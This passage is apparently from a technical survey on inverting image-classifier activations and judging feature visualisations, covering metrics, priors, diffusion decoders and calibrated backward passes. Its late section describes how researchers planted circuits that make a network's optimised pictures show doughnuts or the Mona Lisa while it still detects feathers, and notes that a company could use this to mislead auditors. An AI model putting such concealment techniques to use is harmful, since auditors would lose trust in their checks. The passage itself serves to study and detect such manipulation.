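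The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the simplest of several measures researchers use to compare a reconstruction with the original. It puts squared pixel error on a decibel scale, where higher is better. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so the blurred row with an error of 0.0625 scores 12 decibels.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches by brightness, contrast and structure, which *Synthesizing human-like sketches from natural images using a conditional convolutional decoder* (2020) describes as their means, variances and cross-correlation. A score of 1 means the patches are identical. SSIM compares pixels at the same positions, so it does not necessarily penalise blur. If each row in the edge example counts as one patch, guessing a sharp row gives an average SSIM of about 0.76, and the blurred row gives 0.86. In the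 stripes example, the shifted stripes score −1 and plain grey scores about 0. Even so, when Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues trained networks on a version of SSIM that works at several scales, in *Learning to Generate Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2015), observers reliably preferred their images to those from networks trained on squared or absolute pixel error.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images' activations in several layers of a trained classifier, with weights fitted to human judgements. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced LPIPS and found that distances of this kind matched human judgements much better than squared error or SSIM did, across several architectures and ways of training. DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) applies comparisons like SSIM's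 to a network's activations. It averages over whole feature maps, so replacing one patch of grass with another changes the score little.

LPIPS and DISTS are themselves losses on activations. An image can be close to the original in LPIPS because the network behind LPIPS discards the difference. Scoring an inversion with either measure is circular, because it uses what one network keeps to test what another keeps. If both networks discard exact texture, an inversion with the wrong texture will score well, and the researcher may conclude that the first network recorded the texture.

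Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) ran into a mild form of this problem in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*. They trained inverse networks for SigLIP and SigLIP2, two models of the same architecture that learn from images and captions, and concluded that SigLIP2 keeps more image information. They scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original image, using two networks to compute the embeddings. One of these was a SigLIP2 model. The other was CLIP, which provides better evidence, and SigLIP2 also scored higher with it at all four resolutions. The tiny p-values show that the difference was consistent across 1,000 images, but not that it was large.

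### Whether resemblance to the original should count

Mahendran and Vedaldi do not score their inversions by resemblance to the photograph, because they want to find the differences that a layer ignores. They also argue that a learned inverse may return an average of the images that match the activations, which is less useful than a sample of those images for showing what the activations do not determine.

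In the edge example, a search that returns (0, 1, 1, 1) for the original (0, 0, 1, 1) succeeds completely by this standard, because both rows produce the same activations. But that result's pixel error is 0.25, four times that of the blurred row. Ranking the two results by pixel error would favour the blurred row, even though it produces different activations from the original.

Allakhverdov and colleagues argue instead that the closer a reconstruction is to the original, the more detail the activations must hold. The derivation supports this up to a point, because the smallest possible squared error, E‖x − m‖², equals the variation among photographs that the activations leave undetermined. A low error on new photographs is strong evidence that the activations, together with knowledge of what photographs usually look like, determine the picture.

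A high error is weaker evidence, since the inverse network may be the cause. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) changed only the size of the decoder (the network that turns activations into images). Enlarging it from about 85 million to 450 million parameters raised PSNR from 27.6 to 29.7 decibels, a cut of about 40 per cent in squared error from the same kind of activations. Allakhverdov and colleagues also rescale each activation vector to length 1 before inverting it, so their scores do not reflect any information stored in the length.

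Shu uses the original photograph to set the point at which to examine the network, not as the correct answer. The method traces a chosen feature back through the network as it behaves near that photograph and estimates the state of each earlier layer.

Resemblance clearly should count when someone wants to recover the original. An attacker who has stolen the activations of a private photograph gains little from a different picture that matches them. Similarly, someone recovering a prompt from a language model's activations wants the original prompt. Image generators that work on a vision model's activations also need a decoder that turns those activations into the right picture.

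### Losses for decoding current vision models

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, built generators of this kind. They froze a vision model such as DINOv2 and trained a decoder with a loss much like that of Dosovitskiy and Brox: absolute pixel error, LPIPS and a discriminator. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends the same combination as effective in practice. Some later decoders drop the discriminator. Boduljak and colleagues use only absolute error and LPIPS, weighted equally, and *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* uses LPIPS and a similar distance based on DINO. Its decoder therefore has an advantage on those two distances, which the paper also reports among its results.

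Zheng and colleagues mainly report reconstruction FID (rFID), which compares the mean and covariance of a classifier's activations on all the originals with those on all the reconstructions. Lower is better. rFID does not compare any reconstruction with its own original, so a decoder that returned the test photographs in the wrong order would have a perfect score of zero.

With activations from a model called MAE, their decoder reached an rFID of 0.16, against 0.62 for SD-VAE, the standard autoencoder of the Stable Diffusion image generator. They argue that this challenges the belief that such models cannot recover pixel-level detail. But a discriminator trains the decoder to add realistic detail whether or not the activations specify it, and rFID cannot be used to separate this added detail from detail recovered from the activations.

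The results are less favourable on pixel measures. The first three rows of the table come from *DecQ* (2026), whose own decoder also uses the frozen model's intermediate layers. The last two come from *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) by Du, Xie and colleagues, who decode the average of the 23 DINOv3 layers they use.

| Decoder | rFID | SSIM | PSNR (decibels) |
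|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.61 | 0.74 | 26.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 0.69 | 0.49 | 19.1 |
| *DecQ* | 0.47 | 0.63 | 22.8 |
| All layers, standard decoder | 0.18 | 0.81 | 27.0 |
| All layers, decoder trained on random subsets of layers | 0.42 | 0.83 | 27.5 |

The first two decoders rank in the opposite order by rFID from the one Zheng and colleagues reported with DINOv2 (0.49 against 0.62). The PSNR gap is much larger, nearly 8 decibels, or about six times the squared error. *RAE-AR* (2026) found the same pattern with three such decoders, which had rFID comparable to that of ordinary autoencoders but worse PSNR and SSIM.

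Much of the missing detail is available in earlier layers. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added together the activations of many layers of DINOv3 instead of using only the last. PSNR rose from 18.9 to 27.0 decibels and rFID fell from 0.60 to 0.18. Both measures improved, so the case that the frozen model keeps fine detail is much stronger than it was with rFID alone.

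Making a picture sharp can also lower its PSNR. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) feeds real DINOv2 activations to an image generator and reports 16.9 decibels for one version and 14.3 for another, so a typical pixel is off by 14 or 19 per cent of the full range. The paper nevertheless concludes that the activations provide very good local information. A generator that samples perfectly from the images that fit the activations has twice the squared error of the blurred average of those images, which lowers its PSNR by 3 decibels. The rest of the error could come from the generator or from detail that the activations lack, and PSNR does not separate the two.

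The last two rows of the table compare decoders that receive identical activations, and their ranking depends on the measure. Training on random subsets of layers improved PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS but worsened rFID, which more than doubled. Du and colleagues then gave both decoders the same artificial activations from a generator, which always contain some error. Without guidance, a technique that steers the generator's samples, the decoder trained on random subsets produced the more realistic set of images despite its worse rFID on real photographs, with a Fréchet distance of 2.21 against 3.01. With guidance, the two decoders tied.

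## How priors choose among the matching inputs

When two images produce exactly the same activations, they have the same loss ℓ, so only the prior R can distinguish them in the objective ℓ + λR(x). For example, if a unit adds two pixels, Φ(x) = x₁ + x₂, and the target is 1, every input of the form (t, 1 − t) matches exactly.

On the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, the squared penalty x₁² + x₂² is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where it is 0.5, compared with 1 at (1, 0). The penalty √|x₁| + √|x₂| is lowest at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it is 1, compared with about 1.41 at (0.5, 0.5). With the same unit, target and loss, the squared penalty therefore spreads the brightness evenly over the two pixels, while the square-root penalty puts it all into one. The penalty |x₁| + |x₂| is 1 everywhere between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it does not favour any of these inputs.

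Without a penalty, the starting point determines which matching input the search finds, as it did for the toy unit 2x₁ + x₂. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and from (1, −0.4) it ends at (1.2, −0.2).

A penalty with a noticeable weight also moves the solution off the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Minimising (x₁ + x₂ − 1)² + λ(x₁² + x₂²) gives x₁ = x₂ = 1/(2 + λ). With λ = 0.1, each pixel is 0.476 and the activation is 0.95. With λ = 2, each pixel is 0.25 and the activation is 0.5, half the target.

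### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an image x after one has seen the activations:

p(x | Φ₀) ∝ p(Φ₀ | x) · p(x)

The first factor, the likelihood, is how probable the target would be if x were the input, and the second is the prior. Under the Gaussian noise that justifies squared error, with standard deviation σ in each unit, taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

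−log p(x | Φ₀) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / 2σ² − log p(x) + constant

This has the same form as the objective of an inversion. The squared error is a negative log-likelihood, the penalty is a negative log prior, and the image with the lowest total is the most probable one. A squared penalty amounts to assuming Gaussian pixel values, and the square-root penalty to assuming a density proportional to exp(−k√|x|), which makes most pixels close to zero and a few large. Since an ordinary inversion has no noise in its target, its λ reflects how much mismatch the researcher will accept.

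The most probable image may be unlike a typical one. If two pixels have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1 and must satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 1, the most probable input is (0.5, 0.5), but x₁ still has a standard deviation of 0.71. An input such as (1.2, −0.2) is therefore quite ordinary, but a single optimised image does not show this spread.

### Penalties on pixels

Mahendran and Vedaldi want to search only among natural images, because people apply these networks to natural images and have little reason to care how the networks behave on other inputs. Nobody has a formula for the set of natural images, so Mahendran and Vedaldi use simple stand-ins for it.

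The first keeps pixel intensities within bounds:

N(x) = (1 / HWB⁶) Σ ‖xₚ‖⁶

The sum runs over all pixels p. H and W are the image's height and width, xₚ is the pixel's vector of three colour values measured from the average, and B = 80 is the typical length of that vector. A pixel at twice the typical length adds 64 times as much as a typical one, and beyond twice the typical length the penalty is infinite. The hard limit alone was not enough, because many pixels ended up stuck at it. The 2014 version took the sixth power of each colour value separately. A pixel that differs from the average only in red therefore added nine times as much to the penalty as one of the same length that differs equally in all three colours, so the penalty slightly favoured grey.

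Where normalisation layers cancel the overall contrast, the activations do not determine it, and the bound limits it. In networks without such layers, raising the contrast raises the activations, so activation maximisation would never stop without the bound.

The other penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = (1 / HWV^β) Σ (h² + v²)^(β/2)

Here h and v are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, the sum covers every pixel and colour, and V is a typical size for these differences. The exponent β determines which kind of edge gets the smallest penalty. The table gives the penalty, without constants, for a row of pixels that rises from 0 to 1.

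| β | One step of 1 | Four steps of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

At β = 1, the penalty along a line is the same for a sharp rise as for a gradual one. In two dimensions, the penalty for a raised patch is its height times its perimeter, so the penalty for making one point bright is smallest when only a tiny area around it is raised. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions with β = 1 therefore contain isolated spikes at the positions that the layer samples. Exponents below 1 match the edges in real photographs better but make the spikes worse. At 1.5 and 2, the spikes disappear and the picture blurs. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose 2, which penalises all fine detail, including real edges. Feather and colleagues found that such smoothing made their metamers easier to recognise but harder to match to their targets.

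A prior can also be an operation on the image between gradient steps. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, alternate the two:

x ← r(x + η∇a(x))

where a is the activation to maximise, η is the step size and r is the operation. Each choice of r targets a fault that they saw in unregularised images. Multiplying the image by 1 − θ shrinks extreme pixel values, a slight blur removes fine patterns, and clipping sets pixels to zero if they have small values or little effect on the activation. Shrinking is the same as a gradient step on a squared penalty. In general, though, r need not come from any penalty, and then the Bayesian reading has no log prior to attach to it. Yosinski and colleagues found good combinations of settings by random search.

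### Random shifts and fixed frequencies

Jitter, the random shifting of the image before each forward pass, replaces the loss with its average over shifts τ:

E[ℓ(Φ(shift(x, τ)), Φ₀)]

Suppose a layer reads only the first and third of four pixels and adds them, and the target activation is 2. The striped image (1, 0, 1, 0) and the plain image (1, 1, 1, 1) both match. Jitter shifts the image during optimisation. Shifting the striped image by one place, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which has an activation of 0 and a squared-error loss of 4. The striped image's average loss over the two positions is 2, while the plain image's is still 0. Jitter therefore removes patterns that depend on which pixels the network samples.

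Mahendran and Vedaldi jitter the image, shifting it by up to about a quarter of the layer's stride, which is the distance in pixels between the positions of neighbouring units. Shifting even a real photograph changes its activations slightly, so the reference image itself generally has a loss above zero under jitter. This probably explains why turning jitter off for the last 50 rounds lowered their error. Jitter also tends to hide any dependence a unit has on exact position.

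Transformation robustness extends the idea to small rotations and changes of scale. According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations work well on images, especially with a penalty on fine detail. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the method stops working on newer architectures, however many transformations they add. When they maximised the class scores of a vision transformer, the resulting images had far more energy in fine patterns than photographs do.

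Their method, MACO, fixes that energy in advance. It writes the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude r (its strength) and a phase φ (its position):

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over a set of photographs and optimises only the phases φ. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phases because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO has half as many values to optimise and no λ to set, and the only transformations it needs are random crops and added noise.

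An image of two pixels has two waves, the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂, and the phase of each is its sign. If MACO fixes both magnitudes at 1, it can return only (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (0, −1). To match a target sum of 1, it must return (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the magnitude of the difference were fixed at 0 instead, it would have to return (0.5, 0.5).

MACO has no penalty, but it makes a strong assumption by giving every picture the same amount of each frequency. A blank wall has no fine or broad waves, so if a unit responds most to blank surfaces, MACO cannot produce the input that activates it most.

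### Learned priors

A learned prior takes its idea of a natural image from data. The usual form is a trained generator G, and the search runs over its input, a short list of numbers z:

z* = argmin ℓ(Φ(G(z)), Φ₀) + λ‖z‖²

In Bayesian terms, a generator G used as a prior gives probability zero to images it cannot produce. Suppose a generator for two-pixel images can only produce G(z) = (z, 2z). For a unit that computes x₁ + x₂, with a target activation of 1, optimising z gives (0.33, 0.67) from every starting point. With G(z) = (2z, z), it would give (0.67, 0.33) every time, so agreement between runs does not show that the activation determines the image.

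*Feature Visualization* describes another approach, which uses a model that gives the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Each step of the search adds this to the gradient of the activation. If the search uses the log probability of a class instead of a raw activation, the result is a generative model of that class. The article notes that with a strong enough model, the method becomes similar to looking through the dataset for examples.

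The deep image prior uses an untrained generator. The search keeps the generator's input fixed at random noise and adjusts its weights until the generated image has the right activations. The only prior is the generator's structure, which makes neighbouring pixels depend on shared weights. For example, suppose two pixels are x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a + c, where a, b and c are weights, and the unit depends only on x₁, with a target of 1. A search over the pixels from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0). A search over the weights from zero raises a and b to 0.5 each and ends at (1, 0.5), so the second pixel changes although the unit does not depend on it. Preconditioning has the same effect. Such generators can eventually fit almost any image, including noise, so the result also depends on when the search stops. Onoo and colleagues used an untrained generator to invert heavily perturbed activations.

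*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes its prior from real images and uses no generative model. The method collects reference images, such as photographs of a class or the patches that activate a unit most, and records their activations in several layers. It then searches for an image whose activations have the same distribution in each channel. To compare the distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and pairs them in order, from largest to smallest. For example, activations of (5, 1, 2) and reference values of (2, 6, 3) differ by 1 in every pair after sorting, but by 3, 5 and 1 before it. Repeated patterns raise the loss because they produce more high activations than the reference images do.

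Much of the picture's content here comes from the reference images. Görgün and colleagues point out that photographs of birds also activate channels for grass, which would put grass into the picture for a beak detector. To prevent this, they weight each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen unit, so the picture is only as reliable as that estimate.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies input optimisation to latent diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise from a compressed version of it. The method searches over the compressed image and adds noise according to the model's own schedule. It initialises the search by steering, which amplifies a chosen feature inside the model. That starting point already contains some of what the feature produces, so a match between the final picture and the feature's effects is weaker evidence than if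 the search had started from pure noise.

### Realistic pictures from a diffusion prior

Diffusion models are the strongest priors in use. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) freeze a text-to-image diffusion model and train an add-on network that feeds it the activations from a classifier's last layer before pooling. The combined model samples images, so the same activations can give several. They choose the guidance strength that makes the images most realistic, and they use the same text prompt for every image, a prompt for a high-quality, detailed and professional picture.

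The table shows their results on 10,000 photographs, first with the activations at every position and then with only their average over positions. As with rFID, lower FID values mean more realistic images.

| Classifier | Activations supplied | Cosine similarity to target | Same top class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | All positions | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | All positions | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
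| SwinV2 | All positions | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet50 | Average | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Average | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Average | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

The alignment that Neukirch and colleagues call very good for the two newer classifiers is loose by the standards of an inversion. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.61 to the target has a normalised squared error of at least 1 − 0.61², or 0.63, whatever its length. Mahendran and Vedaldi's searches reached errors of 0.1 to 0.2 on AlexNet, with pictures that clearly did not look like photographs.

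The bottom three rows show that realism is a poor guide to how well an image matches the activations. All three classifiers compute their prediction from the averaged activations alone, so an image that matched the average exactly would always get the same top class. The generated images get it about a fifth of the time. Neukirch and colleagues still rate the images' FID as acceptable, and it is close to the roughly 29 they report for a class-conditioned diffusion model.

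Neukirch and colleagues also tested whether images made from one classifier's activations work on the others. Images made from ResNet50's activations kept their top class in 63 per cent of cases when classified by ResNet50, 60 per cent by ConvNeXt and 65 per cent by SwinV2. By contrast, Feather and colleagues had found that other networks generally could not classify metamers of a standard ResNet50. The diffusion model keeps the images among natural photographs, where classifiers largely agree, and so removes the odd matches that are specific to one network. Neukirch and colleagues read the transfer as a sign of robustness, but it also means that the images no longer show what is peculiar to ResNet50.

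### How strong the prior should be

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's layers for 100 photographs at several prior strengths. A strong prior made the activation error much larger in the early layers but made little or no difference in the deep layers. They also compared how often edges of each strength occur in the reconstructions and in the originals. A weak prior gave the closest agreement for early layers and a strong one for intermediate layers, while the choice mattered little for the deepest layers.

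They then asked 13 people which pictures were easier to understand. The pictures came from 25 photographs and four layers, from an early pooling layer to the class scores, and were made with no prior, a weak one (C = 100) or a strong one (C = 1). Each trial showed two of the three versions, and the study discarded each person's first five answers. People preferred pictures made with a prior at every layer, and strongly favoured the strong prior for very deep layers.

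This is good evidence that simple priors make pictures more interpretable, even with only 13 people. But nobody checked whether what people understood was correct. Both findings arise because so many different images produce nearly the same activations in a deep layer that the search can satisfy a strong prior and still match the activations about as well as before. The prior therefore determines most of the picture in the layers where it worsens the match least.

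*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods on a spectrum by the strength of their priors. With no prior, the search finds noise-like patterns that resemble adversarial examples. With the dataset itself as the prior, it returns real photographs, which may contain things that tend to occur alongside whatever the unit detects. Fel and colleagues designed MACO to work without a learned prior because they consider it impossible to separate the network's contribution from a generator's. They also left learned priors out of their benchmark to keep the comparison fair, since such methods would always win on realism.

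### Separating the prior's share from the network's

A researcher can try to separate the effects of the prior and the network by varying each on its own. The simplest control is to remove the target and run the prior alone, because the network is not needed to explain anything that still appears. Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties then give a uniform image of average colour, so any shape in their inversions must come from something else. A diffusion model without its conditioning still produces a complete, convincing photograph, and *VITAL* still has its reference images.

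Replacing the trained weights with random ones tests whether training matters. If the random network also produces a sharp picture, the same picture from the trained network is no evidence of learning. A sharp picture from a random network does not prove that the detail came from the prior, because such a network can retain a great deal about its input, as the theorems on expanding random networks show.

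Changing the prior is more informative. The table collects the answers from the two-pixel unit with target 1.

| Prior | Input found | Sum | Difference x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Square-root penalty, or MACO with magnitudes of 1 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 or −1 |
| Generator (z, 2z) | (0.33, 0.67) | 1 | −0.33 |
| No penalty, start at (1, −0.4) | (1.2, −0.2) | 1 | 1.4 |

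Only the sum stays the same under every prior, and the sum is what the unit computes. In a real network, a property that appears under several very different priors is much more likely to come from the activations. But priors can also agree because they share an assumption. For example, smoothness penalties and untrained generators would both produce a blurred background.

Several samples from one prior help show what the activations determine if they are compared with samples drawn without the activations. In the Gaussian version of the example, the difference between the pixels has a variance of 2 both before and after the target is known, while the variance of the sum falls from 2 to 0. The activation therefore determines the sum and carries no information about the difference. The same comparison would work for a diffusion model. If the background colour varies as much among samples conditioned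 on the activations as among samples drawn without them, the activations probably carry little information about that colour. The conditioned samples alone would not show this, because a prior that nearly always makes grass green produces consistent grass whatever information the layer kept.

### A calibrated backward pass instead of a search

Shu proposes to stop choosing among matching inputs, based partly on an experiment with 16 photographs and the classifier ResNet18. From each of three random starts, a search ran for 2,000 steps with total variation, a squared penalty and jitter. The activations matched well, with a cosine similarity of 0.958 to the target, but the resulting images had a cosine similarity of only 0.035 to the original photographs and about 0.1 to one another.

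Shu's alternative, source-grounded inversion, runs the original photograph through the network and then sends the chosen activations backwards once, using the network's slopes at that photograph. Ordinary backpropagation already takes the right path back through the network, but it multiplies by the transposed Jacobian Jᵀ, which is not an inverse. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.01. The input (0.05, 3) gives the activations (0.5, 0.03), and multiplying by the same factors again gives (5, 0.0003). Dividing these by the squared factors, 100 and 0.0001, recovers the input.

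The method learns such corrections from examples. For each of a few thousand calibration images it records the backward signal r at a layer and the true activations h there, and then solves a linear regression with a small stabilising term:

G = E[h rᵀ] (E[r rᵀ] + λI)⁻¹

The estimate of h is then Gr. In practice G mixes channels freely but treats each spatial frequency separately. A further correction passes the estimate forward through the network's local slopes and compares the result with the activations above. It then sends the difference back and uses another regression to predict the remaining error. Repeating this layer by layer down the network gives an estimate of the pixels.

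The regression takes a prior from the calibration images, although Shu presents the local computation, and not another prior, as the missing ingredient. For the unit x₁ + x₂, the backward signal is the same for both pixels. If the two pixels vary independently around zero with variances of 4 and 1 in the calibration images, the regression turns a target of 1 into (0.8, 0.2). With equal variances it gives (0.5, 0.5), the same answer as the squared penalty. Both results are the Bayesian averages for Gaussian pixels with those variances.

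On the same 16 photographs, the images from the backward pass had a cosine similarity of 0.939 to the originals. Shu warns that this is not a fair comparison, since the search never sees the original photograph. To test how much this matters, Shu sent the activations of photograph A backwards through ResNet18 with the slopes from photograph B. The output had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A, and exchanging the roles of the photographs reversed the result. Of two vision transformers, Swin-T showed the same pattern less strongly, and in ViT-B/32 the activations had more influence.

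The unit that computes |x| shows how this can happen. The inputs 1 and −1 both give an activation of 1, but the slope at −1 is −1, so the backward pass turns the activation 1 into −1. The correct sign comes from the slope, because the activation does not contain it. In a deep network, the slopes record which units were on in every layer, and that pattern can hold a detailed description of the photograph.

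The zero-target control cannot detect this. Shu reports that a target of zero always gives an output of exactly zero, because the maps contain no added constant. That rules out a fixed template but not information in the slopes, because zero multiplied by any slope is zero. A better sign that the activations matter is that different channels of one photograph give different pictures, with an average similarity of 0.50 for ResNet18 and 0.10 for Swin-T.

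Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, uses a simpler correction that leaves less room for a learned prior. At each stage of the backward pass, it normalises every channel and applies one learned scale and one learned offset. Training adjusts only these numbers so that the combined output reproduces the input photograph. It uses no smoothness penalty or image generator. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the reconstructions scored 0.417 on SSIM, against 0.159 for a trained decoder and 0.075 for a search in the style of Mahendran and Vedaldi. This comparison has the same imbalance, since only the backward pass uses slopes from the original photograph. A control with untrained corrections is more informative. On a vision transformer, the correlation with the input was 0.217 after training and 0.009 before. The untrained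 version still produced 85 per cent as much contrast as the trained one, so visible structure alone would have been weak evidence that the method worked.

The calibrated pass has no random start, and after calibration a source-grounded query on ResNet18 took 0.14 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for the search. The same maps can be reused for new photographs, layers and channels. With one calibration of ViT-B/32, Shu traced each of the 49 image patches back from three depths. At layer 2, 42 per cent of the output's magnitude fell on the patch itself, compared with 6.5 per cent at layer 14. However, ViT-B/32 needed about 4,000 calibration images for good results, the maps for one ConvNeXt model take up 15.5 gigabytes, and any change to the weights requires a new calibration.

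Source-grounded inversion shows which parts of a particular photograph correspond to a chosen set of activations, given how the network processed that photograph. It needs more than the activations, so it does not test what someone could recover from them alone. It also does not show what the layer discarded, which Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to learn from the differences between matching images. For example, for the unit |x| and the input −1, it always returns −1 and does not reveal that 1 would have matched equally well.

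## Whether an optimised picture shows what a unit does on ordinary inputs

Activation maximisation produces synthetic pictures, but people usually want to know when the unit responds to photographs, because the network was trained on photographs. A synthetic picture helps with that only if the unit responds to photographs for the same reasons it responds to the picture.

Suppose a unit takes two numbers, which lie between 0 and 1 in all ordinary inputs, and computes

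x₁ + ReLU(x₁ + 5x₂ − 6)

For ordinary inputs, x₁ + 5x₂ never exceeds 6, so the second term is zero and the unit outputs x₁. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) first raises x₁ alone. Once x₁ passes 3.5, the second term switches on and the gradient becomes (2, 5), so x₂ grows two and a half times as fast as x₁. If the search runs long enough, x₂ ends up larger than x₁, although x₂ has no effect on the unit's response to ordinary inputs.

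### Pictures that researchers replaced on purpose

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) added filters to ResNet50 with a threshold so high that no training photograph activates them. Optimised pictures usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they cross the threshold, and the added filters then determine what the search produces. All 512 units in one layer gave nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy did not change.

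Their other method is a small circuit, which they inserted into Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), an older image classifier. It combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from an optimisation run. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

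A = B + C

Take k = 100 and an input that gives the doughnut unit an activation of D = 3 and the feather unit an activation of F = 7. If the input is a photograph, B is 0 and C is 7, so the new unit A copies the feather unit. If the input comes from an optimisation search, B is 3 and C is 0, so A copies the doughnut unit. A therefore detects feathers in photographs, but maximising its activation produces a picture of doughnuts.

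The classifier can easily tell the inputs of a search from photographs, because a search starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. It was right on 99.5 per cent of images it had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer a circuit with such a classifier and shuffled the optimised pictures among the units, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also replaced the doughnut unit with a filter that stores an image, and the optimised picture then showed the Mona Lisa.

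A company could use such tricks to hide something from an auditor who relies on optimised pictures. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, also replaced units' optimised pictures with little loss in the network's accuracy. The photographs that most excited those units stayed largely the same, so an auditor can check for manipulation by comparing them with the optimised pictures. This check can fail, because other researchers have manipulated a unit's top photographs as well.

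### Whether pictures and photographs take the same path

Deliberate manipulation proves that a unit's optimised picture can fail to show how the unit behaves on photographs, but ordinary networks contain no such circuits. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They chose last-layer units because each stands for a known class. If the optimised picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

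They picked ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each, and used Spearman correlation to compare the pictures' activations with those of photographs at every layer. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a picture made for the cat unit was no more similar to a cat photograph than a pizza photograph was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

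Unfamiliar inputs do not generally score this low. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in those datasets were much more similar to each other than the optimised pictures were to ImageNet photographs.

The test may exaggerate the difference for two reasons. It compares activations position by position, so a picture with cat faces in unusual places can score low even if it activates the same detectors. It also covers only one network and one way of making pictures. A picture could also pass the test and still mislead. If a unit responds to grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but suggest that the unit responds to cows.

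A 2025 comparison by Görgün and colleagues supports this. They made pictures to maximise ResNet50's class scores, then classified them with the same network. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to only 21 per cent of the pictures made with the preconditioned search from *Feature Visualization* and 29 per cent of those made with MACO, because the pictures also contained features of other classes. With *VITAL*, the figure was 99.9 per cent. Its pictures would probably do better on the path test too, but largely because the method optimises them to produce activations like those of photographs.

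### What a maximum can predict

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much a function's maximum reveals about its other values. The inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and the unit's activation f(x) also lies between 0 and 1. The reader receives the exact inputs that give the highest and lowest activations, along with both activations, which is more than any search can guarantee. The reader may then use any rule to predict f(x) for every other input.

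Without any insight into a unit, a reader can always guess halfway between its lowest and highest activations and never be wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule guarantees a smaller error if the reader knows only that f is a neural network. For any unit and any rule, there is another unit with the same highest and lowest activations, reached on the same inputs, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

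Two units with a single input illustrate the proof:

f₁(x) = 2ReLU(x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both functions give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so both can have the same pair of pictures. At x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Any prediction made from the pictures for that input is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions, and the reader cannot tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

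Further assumptions about f help little. The result still holds if the reader knows that f is monotonic or piecewise linear, or that it is a network that minimises its average training loss on some dataset. If f is convex, the worst-case error that can be guaranteed drops from half the range to a quarter at best. A known limit on how fast f can change helps only if the limit is small. Exact prediction is possible when f is constant or is a straight-line function of one input.

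Optimised inputs can fail to distinguish even two linear units. If each input value must lie between 0 and 1, the units (2x₁ + x₂)/3 and (x₁ + 2x₂)/3 both respond most to (1, 1), with an activation of 1, and least to (0, 0), with an activation of 0. Yet their activations for (1, 0) are 0.67 and 0.33. Limiting the length of the input instead of its separate values removes this ambiguity, because the best input is then a scaled copy of the weights.

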